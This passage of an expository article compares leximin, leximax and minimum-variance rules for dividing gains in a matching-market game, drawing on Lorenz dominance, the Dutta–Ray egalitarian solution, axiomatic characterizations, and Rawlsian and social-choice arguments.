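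The last two columns follow the example market. For every $p$ the chosen division lies on the long edge of the core, where the shares of u1, u2, v1 and v2 are $a$, $a-10$, $70-a$ and $110-a$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the condition

$$a^{p-1}+(a-10)^{p-1}=(70-a)^{p-1}+(110-a)^{p-1},$$

whose solution $a$ is u1's share. It rises steadily from 40 to 55 as $p$ increases, so the whole family covers exactly the stretch of core divisions that minimum spread leaves tied.

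Engineers and operations researchers know the lower half of the family as alpha fairness, with $\alpha=1-p$. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, explain that if $i$ has less than $j$, a small gain for $i$ justifies a loss to $j$ up to $(x_j/x_i)^\alpha$ times as large. For someone with 30 and someone with 60, this rate is 2 when $\alpha=1$, 32 when $\alpha=5$ and 1,024 when $\alpha=10$. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, the rule approaches leximin, which gives the worse-off person absolute priority. Chen and Hooker add that $\alpha$ has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to choose a value for a given application.

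Alpha fairness stops at $\alpha=0$, where only the total counts, because when $p$ is above 1, giving an agent more money while taking nothing from anyone else makes the objective worse. Minimum variance has the same defect, since a gain to one agent alone usually raises the variance. Such gains never arise within a core, where the total is fixed, but the rules with $p$ above 1 would be a poor guide for choosing between divisions with different totals.

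### When the limits hold

For two fixed lists of shares, large powers lead to leximax because, at the first place where the descending lists differ, the larger entry raised to a high enough power outweighs all the entries from that place on in the other list combined. But the power needed depends on the two lists, and a core usually contains infinitely many divisions, so this comparison alone doesn't show where the minimizers end up as the power grows.

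Minimizing the $p$-norm and letting $p$ grow is called the Pólya algorithm. Marano, Navas and Quesada (2002), in *Rate of Convergence of the Discrete Polya Algorithm from Convex Sets*, recall that on some convex sets with curved boundaries the minimizers need not converge to the "strict uniform approximation", which for non-negative shares is the leximax point. A core is defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so its faces are flat and the minimizers do converge to that point. *Rate of convergence of the Pólya algorithm from polyhedral sets* (2005) proves that on such sets the distance to the limit is at most a constant divided by $p$. In the example market convergence is much faster, with u1's share within 0.5 of its limit at $p=10$ and within 0.04 at $p=20$.

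Suppose that, as $p$ grows, the minimizers approached some division $y$ other than the leximax division. Because the core has flat faces, a small step from any minimizer close enough to $y$, in the direction from $y$ to the leximax division, would stay inside the core. Among the agents whose shares differ between the two divisions, those with the largest share in $y$ must all get less under leximax. Otherwise, averaging the two divisions would improve on leximax. The step would therefore lower these agents' shares, which dominate the change in the sum when $p$ is large. The sum would then fall below its minimum, which is impossible.

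The same argument, applied to the smallest shares, proves the limit at the leximin end. Here the sum must leave out agents who receive nothing in every core division, such as the non-essential agents of an assignment game, because zero raised to a negative power is infinite. Vazirani shows that some core division gives every essential agent a positive share, so the sum over them can be finite.

### Gains and costs

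Leximin and leximax swap when the same division is written as costs instead of gains. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) states that a list is min-max fair on a set exactly when its negative is max-min fair on the negated set. The person with the smallest gain has the largest cost, so lowering the largest cost is the same as raising the smallest gain.

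Suppose each of the four agents in the example market has already spent 100 and receives their share as a refund. The remaining costs are (60, 70, 70, 30) under the leximin division and (45, 55, 85, 45) under the leximax division. Applying leximin to these costs makes the smallest cost as large as possible, so it selects the second list, in which v1 bears the largest cost, 85. Protecting the agent who bears the most requires applying leximax to the costs instead.

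Radunović and Le Boudec use min-max fairness in this way to spread work over servers. In their example, two servers must together send a client at least 7 units of data, and the second can send at most 3. The min-max fair loads are 4 and 3, which keep the busiest server's load as low as possible.

Gangam and colleagues use the same definitions of leximin and leximax for profits and costs. In their spanning-tree game, agents share the cost of a network that connects them all to a common source. The leximin division first raises the smallest payment, which helps the agent who pays the most only indirectly. The leximax division puts that agent first, because it starts by lowering the largest payment.

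Minimum variance picks the same division when shares are restated as costs. If each cost is 100 minus a share, it is as far from the mean cost as that share is from the mean share, so the variance is the same. No other member of the power family has this symmetry in general.

### Where zero lies

In the example market, an agent's share measures only their gain from trading, not their savings or other income. Applying a fairness rule to the shares therefore treats everyone as equally well off before trading. If they aren't, accounting for the differences can drastically change which division the rule chooses.

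Suppose v1 already has 50 from elsewhere and the others have nothing. If the rules apply to final holdings instead of shares, the most equal split within each pair leaves u1 and v1 with 60 each, and u2 and v2 with 50 each. That requires shares of (60, 50, 10, 50), which are stable because u1 and v2 together get exactly 110. All three rules now choose this division. Seller v1's share falls from 30 to 10 under leximin, and from 22.5 to 10 under minimum variance, only because of the outside income.

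If everyone had the same outside income, all three rules would still choose the same divisions. Adding a constant to every entry doesn't change how any two sorted lists compare, and it leaves the variance unchanged, a property that Cowell calls translation independence. Other members of the power family lack this property. If each agent had 100 in the bank and the rule counted that money, the division with the largest product would give u1 about 46.2 instead of 43.5. As the common sum grows, every member with a fixed $p$ approaches minimum variance, because the shares become small relative to that sum and only the squared term still distinguishes the divisions.

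Chen and Hooker raise a related worry about the product rule, which bargaining theory applies to the parties' gains over a "default" position. The default is what they fall back on if talks fail. An unfair default can produce an unfair result even when the bargaining is rational. The same objection holds for leximin, leximax and minimum variance when they are applied to gains from trade.

### Absolute and proportional shares

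Cowell contrasts the variance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Doubling every income quadruples the variance but leaves the coefficient unchanged. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reviews questionnaire studies in which some respondents judged inequality by proportional gaps, others by absolute gaps, and others by something in between. It also reports that their answers could depend on how large the incomes were.

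Within a single core, this disagreement has no effect because every division has the same mean, so the two measures rank the divisions identically. Converting every share from dollars to euros, or to a percentage of the total, doesn't change what leximin and leximax choose either.

Measuring each agent against a separate benchmark does change the result. A natural benchmark is the gain of the agent's own pair, which is 70 for u1 and v1 and 100 for u2 and v2. Leximin then chooses $a=45.3$, which gives v1 and u2 about 35% of their pairs' gains. Leximax chooses the same division, because the two percentages in a pair add up to 100, so raising the lowest percentage is the same as lowering the highest. Minimum variance of the percentages gives $a=43.2$. Seller v1 gets 24.7 under leximin and leximax and 26.8 under minimum variance, which previously gave v1 an amount between the other two.

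### What the rules assume about people

Leximin and leximax require only comparisons of who is better off than whom, which social choice theorists call comparisons of levels. If everyone's satisfaction grows with money in the same way, for example with its square root or its logarithm, the order of all the shares stays the same and so does the chosen division.

Minimum variance requires comparing both levels and differences of satisfaction between people, because it measures each person's satisfaction from a common mean and weighs the size of one person's loss against the size of another's gain. If satisfaction is the square root of money, minimizing the variance of satisfaction gives u1 about 44.3 instead of 47.5, and house 1 costs 25.7 instead of 22.5. Satisfaction can be rescaled without affecting the result only by changing everyone's unit by the same factor or shifting everyone's zero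 point by the same amount.

Even comparing levels is demanding when people's circumstances differ. Cowell describes the usual practice of dividing a household's income by the number of "equivalent adults" who live on it. Suppose v2 is a household of two adults, the other three agents live alone, and v2's share counts at half its value. Leximin still gives (40, 30, 30, 70), since v2's 70 counts as 35 and u2 and v1 remain the poorest. But leximax now gives v2 73.3, which counts as 36.7, equal to u1's share. Seller v1 gets 33.3, more than under leximin.

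Radunović and Le Boudec cover such cases by giving each agent their own increasing function and applying max-min fairness to the results. The choice of division then depends on those functions, which someone has to supply. Ranking divisions by the product of shares requires no comparison between people beyond the default position, because doubling one person's scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Chen and Hooker regard this as a weakness, since it arguably excludes comparisons that a judgement of fairness requires.

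## When do the three rules agree?

In the glove market the core contains only one division, so any rule that chooses from the core must pick it. The three rules can also agree when the core contains many divisions, provided one division Lorenz dominates all the others, meaning that it is more equal in a sense common to leximin, leximax and minimum variance.

### Lorenz dominance and the transfer principle

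Take two divisions of the same total and, in each, add up the shares starting from the smallest. Division $x$ Lorenz-dominates division $y$ if

$$x_{(1)}+\dots+x_{(k)}\ \ge\ y_{(1)}+\dots+y_{(k)}\quad\text{for every } k,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $k$. When three people share 24, (6, 8, 10) dominates (4, 8, 12), because its running totals are 6, 14 and 24 against 4, 12 and 24. Neither (4, 4, 16) nor (3, 9, 12) dominates the other. The first gives more to the poorest person, and the second gives more to the poorest two together.

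This definition rests on the transfer principle, which says that a transfer from a richer to a poorer agent reduces inequality if it does not reverse their order. For example, moving 2 from the richest person to the poorest turns (4, 8, 12) into (6, 8, 10). Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved that $x$ dominates $y$ exactly when a series of such transfers turns $y$ into $x$, ignoring which agent holds which share. Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, describe the Lorenz criterion as a minimal set of ethical judgements that most people accept. Ranking every pair of divisions requires further judgements, on which there is less agreement.

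All three rules respect dominance. Suppose $x$ dominates $y$.

- At the first place where the two ascending lists differ, the earlier entries cancel, so $x$ has the larger entry there and leximin prefers it.
- The totals are equal, so the $k$ richest agents hold no more in $x$ than in $y$, for every $k$. At the first difference counted from the top, $x$ therefore has the smaller entry, and leximax prefers it.
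- Moving an amount $t$ across a gap $g$ lowers the sum of squares by $2t(g-t)$, which is positive whenever the transfer is smaller than the gap. Every step from $y$ to $x$ therefore lowers the variance.

If one core division dominates all the others, all three rules choose it. So does every other member of the power family.

### The procedure for convex games

Dutta and Ray proved that the core of a convex game, in which agents never add less as a group grows, always contains a division that dominates the rest, and they gave a procedure for finding it:

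1. Find the group with the highest average worth, meaning its worth divided by its size. If several groups tie, take the largest. Pay each member that average.
2. Set these agents aside. For each group of the remaining agents, count only what it adds to the worth of those already paid, and again find the highest average.
3. Continue until everyone has a share.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 can earn 8 together, all three agents can earn 9, and every other group earns nothing. The average earnings per agent are 4 for agents 1 and 2, 3 for all three, and 0 for every other group. Agents 1 and 2 have the highest average, so they get 4 each. Agent 3 adds 1 to what they earn and gets 1, so the division is (4, 4, 1).

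Adding the shares in (4, 4, 1) from smallest to largest gives running totals of 1, 5 and 9, and no core division has a higher total at any step. Agents 1 and 2 must together receive at least 8, so agent 3 gets at most 1, and the smallest share can't be larger than that. The poorer of agents 1 and 2 gets at most half of what agent 3 leaves, so that agent and agent 3 together get at most 5. Any other core division can be turned into (4, 4, 1) by transfers from richer to poorer agents. From (6, 2.5, 0.5), for example, agent 1 gives 0.5 to agent 3 and then 1.5 to agent 2.

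If agent 1 could also earn 5 without agent 2's help, the procedure would start with agent 1 alone, because 5 is more than 4. Agent 2 would then add 3 and agent 3 would add 1. The result would be (5, 3, 1), the same division that Dietzenbacher (2019) reaches for almost the same game in *The Procedural Egalitarian Solution and Egalitarian Stable Games*.

Dutta and Ray apply the procedure to a worker-run firm. Any group of workers can start a firm by paying the same fixed cost. Suppose three workers can produce 10, 9 and 5, and the cost is 3. The first worker alone would net 7, the first two would net 16, or 8 each, and all three would net 21, or 7 each. The procedure gives the first two workers 8 each and the third 5, so the two most productive workers pay the whole cost. Splitting the cost equally gives (9, 8, 4), which is also stable, but (8, 8, 5) dominates it.

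### Breakaway groups that must share equally too

Dutta and Ray started from an imagined society rather than from the core. Its members believe in equality as a social goal but act selfishly in daily life, and they agree on a sharing rule before anyone knows what they will be able to earn. The rule has to survive the threat that some group will leave. But a group that leaves is itself a smaller society, and its members would have agreed to the same egalitarian rule.

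Dutta and Ray's participation constraints make threats weaker than they are in the core. In the core, a group can object to any division that gives its members less in total than the group's worth, because it could split the difference however it liked. Under Dutta and Ray's constraints, it can object only if its own egalitarian division would give every member at least as much as they have now, and somebody more. The definition starts with single agents, then moves to pairs, groups of three, and so on. The divisions that survive every such objection form the "Lorenz core", which contains the ordinary core. The Dutta–Ray solution is a division in the Lorenz core that no other division there Lorenz-dominates. There is never more than one, which is surprising because Lorenz dominance leaves many pairs of divisions unranked.

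In one of their examples, four agents earn 2 together, agents 2 and 3 can earn 1.05, agents 3 and 4 can earn 1.9, and any other group can earn only what these pairs within it earn. The Dutta–Ray solution is (0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95). It lies outside the core because agents 2 and 3 receive 1 together and could earn 1.05 on their own. But if they left, they would have to split the 1.05 equally, and agent 3 would get 0.525 instead of 0.95.

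The solution may also fail to exist, as in Dutta and Ray's example of the glove market. If Ann, who owns the only left glove, went off with Bob or Carol, the two would have to take ½ each. She would refuse if she already had more than ½, so every division that gives her more than ½ is admissible. At exactly ½ she would be willing, and at least one of Bob and Carol would have less than ½ and gain by joining her, so no such division is admissible. Giving Ann 0.51 and the others 0.245 each is therefore admissible, but giving her 0.501 and splitting the rest equally is more equal. Her share can always be moved closer to ½, so no admissible division is the most equal. The core, in contrast, gives Ann everything.

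The three rules can disagree even when a game and all its subgames have nonempty cores, as in the glove market, which is an assignment game. They agree in convex games, because the Dutta–Ray solution exists, lies in the core and Lorenz-dominates every other core division.

### Why matching markets are different

Assignment games are almost never convex. In the example market, seller v1 adds 70 when joining buyer u1 alone, but nothing when joining u1 and v2, who already earn 110 together. Convexity fails in this way whenever an agent could gain with either of two partners, because the less valuable partner adds nothing once the better one is present. A convex assignment game therefore consists of separate pairs that don't compete with each other.

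Without convexity, the core need not contain a dominating division. These are the running totals for the example market:

| Rule | Poorest agent | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 30 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Minimum variance | 22.5 | 60 | 107.5 | 170 |
| Leximax | 15 | 60 | 115 | 170 |

The leximin division is ahead in the first column and the leximax division in the third, so no division in the table dominates another. The transfer principle therefore does not rank them.

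It can still rule out most of the core. Here $a$ is u1's share, $b$ is v2's, and stability requires $a+b\ge110$. If $a+b$ is above 110, then $a$ is more than 35 or $b$ is more than 50, so at least one of u1 and v2 has more than their partner. A small transfer to that partner keeps the division stable and makes it more equal. So only divisions on the long edge of the triangle, where $a+b=110$, can be undominated.

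On that edge the shares of u1, u2, v1 and v2 are $a$, $a-10$, $70-a$ and $110-a$. There are three cases:

- For $a$ between 40 and 55, the running totals are $70-a$, 60 and $60+a$. Raising $a$ lowers the first and raises the third, so no division in this range dominates another.
- For $a$ below 40, the totals are $a-10$, at most 60, and $60+a$. The leximin division, with 30, 60 and 100, dominates all of these.
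- For $a$ above 55, the totals are $70-a$, at most 60, and $170-a$. The leximax division, with 15, 60 and 115, dominates all of these.

The undominated core divisions are thus the segment from the leximin point to the leximax point, the same stretch that minimum spread leaves tied.

Hougaard, Peleg and Thorlund-Petersen (1999; journal version 2001), in *On the Set of Lorenz-Maximal Imputations in the Core*, study this set for every game with a core. They relate membership in the set to maximizing a welfare function that sums the same increasing, concave function of each agent's share. In the example market, the division chosen by each of the three rules maximizes a welfare function of this kind. For leximin, the function counts each dollar double until an agent has 30, and once after that. The sum is then 170 plus the part of each share below 30. It reaches its maximum of 290 only when everyone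 has at least 30, which happens only at the leximin division. Moving the threshold to 55 selects the leximax division, the only one where nobody has more than 55. For minimum variance, the function is $340x-x^2$, which increases over the whole relevant range. Its first term adds the same total to every core division, so maximizing the sum minimizes the variance.

Someone who accepts only the transfer principle has no reason to object to any of the three rules or to prefer one over the others, because the principle narrows the choice to the Lorenz-undominated set and no further.

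Two of the rules can also agree while the third differs. Dutta and Ray construct a non-convex four-agent game whose undominated core divisions run from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5). Leximin chooses the second, where the smallest share is larger. Leximax chooses the first, and so does minimum variance, with a sum of squares of 30 against 31. The Dutta–Ray solution also exists in this game and is (1, 2, 3, 4).

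### The egalitarian core: one transfer at a time

Arin and Inarra also defined a larger set, the "egalitarian core". It contains every core division where any single transfer from a richer to a poorer agent would take the division out of the core. Formally, whenever $i$ has more than $j$, some group that includes $i$ but not $j$ receives exactly its worth, so $i$ cannot pay $j$ without giving that group a reason to leave.

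On the long edge of the example market, the pairs u1–v1, u2–v2 and u1–v2 all receive exactly their worth, so the only possible transfers are from v1 to u1 and from u2 to v2. The first would go from richer to poorer only if $70-a$ were more than $a$, and the second only if $a-10$ were more than $110-a$. Neither holds when $a$ is between 35 and 60, so the egalitarian core is that segment. It reaches 5 beyond the undominated segment at each end.

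The extra divisions pass the test only because it covers one transfer at a time. At $a=35$ the shares of u1, u2, v1 and v2 are 35, 25, 35 and 75. If v1 pays 5 to u2 and v2 pays 5 to u1, both payments go from richer to poorer, and together they produce the leximin division. But the first payment alone would leave u1 and v1 with a total of 65, less than the 70 they can earn together, and the second alone would leave u2 and v2 with a total of 95, less than the 100 they can earn.

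*Monotonicity and egalitarianism* gives a starker example. Four agents earn 4 together, and every pair except agents 1 and 2 can earn 2. Equal shares of 1 are stable, so all three rules choose them. Yet (0, 0, 2, 2) is also in the egalitarian core. If agent 3 pays agent 1, agents 2 and 3 have less than 2 between them and leave. Any other single payment from a richer agent to a poorer one fails for the same reason, so agents 3 and 4 would have to pay at the same time. Being in the egalitarian core is therefore only a weak reason to choose a division, though the theorems about axioms below use it as a minimum requirement.

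### Agreement beyond convex games

Dutta and Ray's proof requires only a condition weaker than convexity, which Llerena and Mauri (2016) identify in *On the existence of the Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution*. Suppose the agents in a core division $x$ are sorted into levels by share, highest first, and for every $k$ the agents on the top $k$ levels together receive exactly their worth. Then $x$ dominates every other core division and is also the Dutta–Ray solution. Llerena and Mauri call a game with such a division an exact partition game.

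To see why, let $y$ be any core division other than $x$. The $m$ agents on the top level of $x$ together get exactly their worth in $x$ and at least that much in $y$, so the $m$ richest agents in $y$ hold at least as much as the $m$ richest in $x$. The same holds at the end of each later level. Within a level, the running total of $x$ rises in equal steps, because everyone there has the same share. The running total of $y$ rises in steps that never get bigger, because shares are added from largest to smallest. If it is at least as high as that of $x$ at both ends of the level, it is therefore at least as high in between. So for every $k$, the richest $k$ agents hold at least as much in $y$ as in $x$, which leaves no more for the poorest. The two sorted lists cannot be identical, because the average of $x$ and $y$ would then dominate $x$, which the argument above rules out.

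In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 together receive 8, which is their worth, and all three together receive 9. In the example market, the leximin division fails at the first level because only v2 has the largest share, 70, and it can earn nothing on its own.

Llerena and Mauri's class includes all convex games and assignment games with a "dominant diagonal", where each pair in the best matching gains at least as much as either partner could gain with anyone else. Splitting every pair's gain in half is stable in these assignment games, because any $i$ and $j$ from different pairs each receive half of a gain at least as large as the one they could make together. Partners receive equal amounts, so every level consists of whole pairs, and each pair receives exactly what it earns.

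Even splits can be stable under a weaker condition, and the rules still agree when they are. In the example market, even splits would give u1 35 and v2 50. If u1 and v2 could gain only 85 together instead of 110, the division (35, 50, 35, 50) would be stable and all three rules would choose it.

The rules would also agree if the two matched pairs had equal gains. If u1 and v1 could gain 100 instead of 70, like u2 and v2, the division (55, 45, 45, 55) would be in the core. Agents u1 and v2 would each receive the largest share, 55, for a total of exactly the 110 they could earn together, so the division would dominate all others. When the first pair's gain lies between 70 and 100, u1's share is larger under leximax than under leximin by half the difference between the pairs' gains, which is 15 in the example. In this market, the rules disagree only when the pairs' gains differ and an outside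 match is valuable enough to rule out even splits.

The three rules can disagree even in games with a large core, a class that also contains the convex games. A small change to the earlier four-person game shows this. A core is large if any list of demands that satisfies every group, even one that adds up to more than the total, can be reduced to a core division without raising anybody's demand. In the original game, everyone together earns 12, and agent 1 can earn 7 with either agent 2 or agent 3. The demands (0, 7, 7, 0) satisfy every group and add up to 14, but lowering either 7 would leave a pair with less than it can earn, so the core is not large.

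If agent 1 can now earn 2 alone, the core still contains the same divisions, because the two pairs' claims already force agent 1's share to be at least 2. The demands (0, 7, 7, 0) no longer satisfy agent 1, and the core becomes large, but the three rules still choose three different divisions.

### Axioms that single out a rule

When the rules disagree, one can compare them by their general properties. An axiomatic characterization is a proof that exactly one rule satisfies a short list of properties.

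The oldest characterizations of the Dutta–Ray solution use consistency. Suppose some agents leave with their shares and the others divide what remains again. Any of the remaining agents can still work with those who left by paying them their agreed shares. A rule is consistent if it gives the remaining agents the same shares as before. In the three-agent example, if agent 2 leaves with 4, agents 1 and 3 have 5 to divide. Agent 1 could earn 8 with agent 2, pay out 4 and keep 4, while agent 3 could get nothing this way. The most equal stable split of the 5 gives 4 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 3, the same as in the original division.

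Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1990 that on convex games the Dutta–Ray solution is the only rule that is consistent in this sense and, with two agents, divides as equally as their individual worths allow. Dietzenbacher shows that on a wider class of games both leximax and the rule that maximizes the product of shares have these two properties, and that these rules can give different divisions.

Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2021), in *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games*, survey the later work and add new results. One of these uses only two properties. The rule must choose from the core, and for any level of income, the agents at or above that level must together receive no more than their coalition's worth. These properties require exactly the structure that defines an exact partition game, so they pick out the Dutta–Ray solution on convex games,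 but no division of the example market can satisfy them.

Calleja and colleagues also consider what happens when the total grows while the worths of smaller groups stay the same. The Dutta–Ray solution gives the extra money to the poorest first. If the three agents could earn 10 together instead of 9, the division would change from (4, 4, 1) to (4, 4, 2), and at 12 everyone would have 4.

For any game with a core, Llerena and Mauri characterize the whole set of undominated divisions instead of a single one. They use a weak form of consistency, a guarantee that nobody gets less than they can earn alone, and two dominance properties. No selected division may dominate another, and every core division left out must be dominated by a selected one. These dominance properties nearly restate the definition of the set, so the theorem's main contribution is deriving stability from consistency.

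In their 2008 paper, Arin and colleagues require three properties that do not mention equality: continuity, equal treatment of interchangeable agents, and "independence of irrelevant core allocations", meaning that the choice stays the same if the core shrinks but still contains the chosen division. Any rule that has these properties and chooses from the core must choose egalitarian divisions. For example, a rule might give $i$ more than $j$ although the two could swap shares and stay in the core. If the core shrinks to only the chosen division, the swapped one, and those in between, $i$ and $j$ become interchangeable. Equal treatment then requires equal shares, but independence requires the original, unequal division, so the rule cannot satisfy both.

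All three rules pass these tests, so distinguishing them requires a stronger property. Arin, Kuipers and Vermeulen (2003), in *Some characterizations of egalitarian solutions on classes of TU-games*, replace continuity with aggregate monotonicity, which requires that nobody's share falls when the total grows and the worth of every smaller coalition stays the same. On games with large cores, only leximax satisfies the resulting set of properties.

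Suppose the four agents in the example market find a saving of 10 that requires all of them to take part, which raises the total from 170 to 180.

| Rule | Shares of 170 (u1, u2, v1, v2) | Shares of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40, 30, 30, 70 | 45, 35, 35, 65 |
| Minimum variance | 47.5, 37.5, 22.5, 62.5 | 50, 40, 30, 60 |
| Leximax | 55, 45, 15, 55 | 55, 45, 25, 55 |

Under leximin, v2 loses 5 even though the market as a whole gains 10. The extra money goes to u1 and v1, which lets leximin raise both of the poorest agents to 35, but u2's increase comes out of v2's share. Minimum variance takes 2.5 from v2. Leximax gives the whole 10 to v1 and takes nothing from anyone. Under leximin and minimum variance, v2 would have a reason to oppose the saving, which would not happen without v2.

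*Monotonicity and egalitarianism* determines how far this argument for leximax extends. It uses a procedure that Dietzenbacher, Borm and Hendrickx introduced in 2017. Each group offers its members equal shares, and agents lock in a share when nobody in the group has a better offer elsewhere. In the example market, u1 and v2 lock in 55 each. Agent u2 can then get 45 by working with v2, and v1 can get 15 by working with u1. The four claims add up to the total of 170 and are the leximax division. Games in which the claims add up to the total are "egalitarian stable". They include all convex games, all games with large cores, and all games where equal division is stable. For these games, leximax is the only rule that satisfies aggregate monotonicity and always chooses from the egalitarian core.

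Outside that class, no rule can have both properties. In the glove market, Ann gets 1 in the only core division. Suppose the three could earn 1.5 together while each pair with Ann still earned 1. Equal shares of ½ would then be stable, and the egalitarian core would contain no other division. Under any of the three rules, Ann would lose half of her share because the group had become richer.

Dietzenbacher's other characterization of leximax on egalitarian stable games combines consistency with an upper limit that stops anyone from receiving more than the highest average worth of any group. In the example market this limit is 55, the average for u1 and v2. Leximin and minimum variance both exceed it, giving v2 70 and 62.5. But the limit already builds in the first step of leximax, which is to hold down the largest share, so the theorem will not persuade people who doubt that the largest share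 matters this much.

Aggregate monotonicity is more neutral, but it matters less in matching markets than in general games, because the total in an assignment game cannot rise unless some pair's gain also rises. If a saving needs all four traders, as in the table, the market is no longer an assignment game.

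## What is the case for and against putting the worst-off first?

Seller v1, the poorest agent in the example market, gets 30 under leximin, 22.5 under minimum variance and 15 under leximax. The best-known argument for helping the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and many objections to leximin began as objections to his argument.

### From the difference principle to leximin

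Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", where nobody knows their own class, talents or plans in life. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, under which economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. For example, entrepreneurs can justly expect to earn more than unskilled workers if lowering the entrepreneurs' expectations would make the workers even worse off.

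Part of Rawls's argument is that free trade turns people's starting assets into an efficient outcome, but those assets depend on inherited wealth, talent and luck, which nobody deserves. Equal opportunity can reduce the influence of class, but it still leaves incomes to the "natural lottery" of talents, and Rawls sees no more reason to let talent determine them than to let class do so.

The simple form of the difference principle, which economists call maximin, depends only on the worst-off position. Rawls also describes a "lexical" form that compares the second worst-off when the worst-off are equally well placed, then the third, and so on. He thought real societies would rarely need it, but the economist Amartya Sen considered the extra steps essential. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen notes that maximin can violate the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above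 another if somebody gains and nobody loses. For example, maximin rates (10, 20) and (10, 30) as equally good. Sen shortened the lexical form's name, "lexicographic maximin", to "leximin".

The Pareto principle never decides between divisions in the core, because the total is fixed and one agent can gain only if another loses. Leximin's extra steps still help by breaking ties that maximin leaves. Suppose the example market gains a third pair, u3 and v3, who can gain 200 together and nothing with anyone else. The smallest share still cannot exceed 30, so maximin accepts any split of the 200 that leaves both of them with at least 30. Leximin gives them 100 each. Rawls expected the economic links between classes to make the lexical steps unnecessary, but a market can split into parts with no such links.

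Leximin over a core differs from Rawls's principle in what it compares and where it applies. Rawls compares people's prospects of "primary goods", the things a rational person wants whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Leximin here compares money gains from one market, where the agent who gains least may be the richest person. Rawls also applies his principle to the basic structure of society, through representative members of its classes, and calls it a mistake to require every single transaction to be just in itself.

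Rawls denies that one can say, in the abstract, whether one distribution of a given stock of goods among known people is better than another. He reserves the term "allocative justice" for dividing goods that the recipients did not produce and have no prior claims on. The traders in a market game produced their gain themselves, and the worths of the groups represent claims on it, so their problem fits neither of his categories. Leximin therefore needs its own defence, even though it has the same form as the difference principle.

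### Hammond's equity condition

In the 1970s several economists tried to supply that defence by ranking all possible lists of shares, including lists with different totals, and asking which conditions a ranking should meet. Peter Hammond's equity condition concerns a conflict between two people, $i$ and $j$, when everybody else is equally well off under both options, $x$ and $y$. It ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever

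$$y_i<x_i<x_j<y_j .$$

Person $i$ is the worse off of the two under both options, so the option $i$ prefers wins. For example, (12, 20, 40) beats (10, 50, 40), although the first person gains only 2 and the second loses 30. Bosmans and Ooghe describe this as approving a "leaky" transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person, however much of it is lost on the way.

They also recall Hammond's 1976 theorem that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies the equity condition, the Pareto principle and anonymity, which means that swapping people's positions makes no difference. Ranking options by their total satisfies the Pareto principle and anonymity but not the equity condition, and it is indifferent between all core divisions.

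The proof strings together small conflicts. In the example market, it leads from the leximax division to the leximin division in three steps, with shares in the order u1, u2, v1, v2:

1. Start from (55, 45, 15, 55). Raise v1 from 15 to 20 and lower u2 from 45 to 25. The equity condition counts the result, (55, 25, 20, 55), as better.
2. Raise v1 from 20 to 22 and lower u1 from 55 to 35. This gives (35, 25, 22, 55), which is better again.
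3. The leximin division, (40, 30, 30, 70), gives all four agents more than this, so the Pareto principle ranks it higher still.

The lists in the middle add up to 155 and 137, not 170, so they are not core divisions. This limits what the theorem can show about choices within a core. When two people are in conflict and their combined amount stays the same, the equity condition reduces to the transfer principle, which leximin, leximax and minimum variance all satisfy. The condition supports leximin over the other two only because of how it ranks leaky transfers, and no transfer within a core is leaky. Someone who accepts the condition only when nothing is lost therefore has no reason here to prefer leximin.

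The chain also turns conflicts between two people into a conflict between one person and many. In each of the first two steps, v1 gains at the expense of one other agent, and by the end v1 has prevailed over both u1 and u2. With more steps, one person could prevail over a million. Sen regards this move from two people to many as the source of leximin's least acceptable feature. He finds it easier to judge that inequality between two people has fallen when they are the whole community than when there are others.

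*Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) presents the same step as a strength. If choices may depend only on people's levels of welfare, and each conflict between two people has an equitable solution, then every social choice is equitable in the same sense. *Hammond Equity* (Tungodden, 1999) shows that a much weaker condition on two people is enough to characterize leximin. Rejecting the most extreme leaky transfers may therefore not be enough to avoid leximin if we keep the other axioms.

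### What the planner may compare

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. They asked what a planner can know about people's welfare. Suppose the planner can tell who is better off than whom but cannot compare the sizes of gains and losses. Stretching everyone's welfare scale in the same way then changes nothing the planner can see. In the earlier conflict, a suitable stretch can make the gain from 10 to 12 look enormous and the loss from 50 to 20 look trivial, and another stretch can do the reverse. The planner's verdict therefore can't depend on the amounts, and one side must win every such conflict.

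D'Aspremont and Gevers consider a planner who can compare people's welfare levels but not their gains and losses. They impose four requirements: anonymity, the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives (the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two) and separability (people whose welfare never changes have no influence). Under these requirements, when two people's interests conflict, the planner must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. Ruling out the second case leaves leximin. If the planner can instead compare gains and losses but not levels, the same requirements lead to utilitarianism, which ranks options by total welfare. The choice between leximin and utilitarianism thus follows from an assumption about which comparisons are possible. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that the restriction to levels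 was natural, and suggested that a planner who can compare welfare at all should be able to compare both levels and gains.

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers examined that case in 1978. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, restates their theorem. If levels and gains are both comparable, a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity and separability must be one of three:

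- leximin;
- the opposite rule, which favours the best-off and which social choice theorists call leximax;
- "weak utilitarianism", which prefers the larger total and leaves open how to rank options with equal totals.

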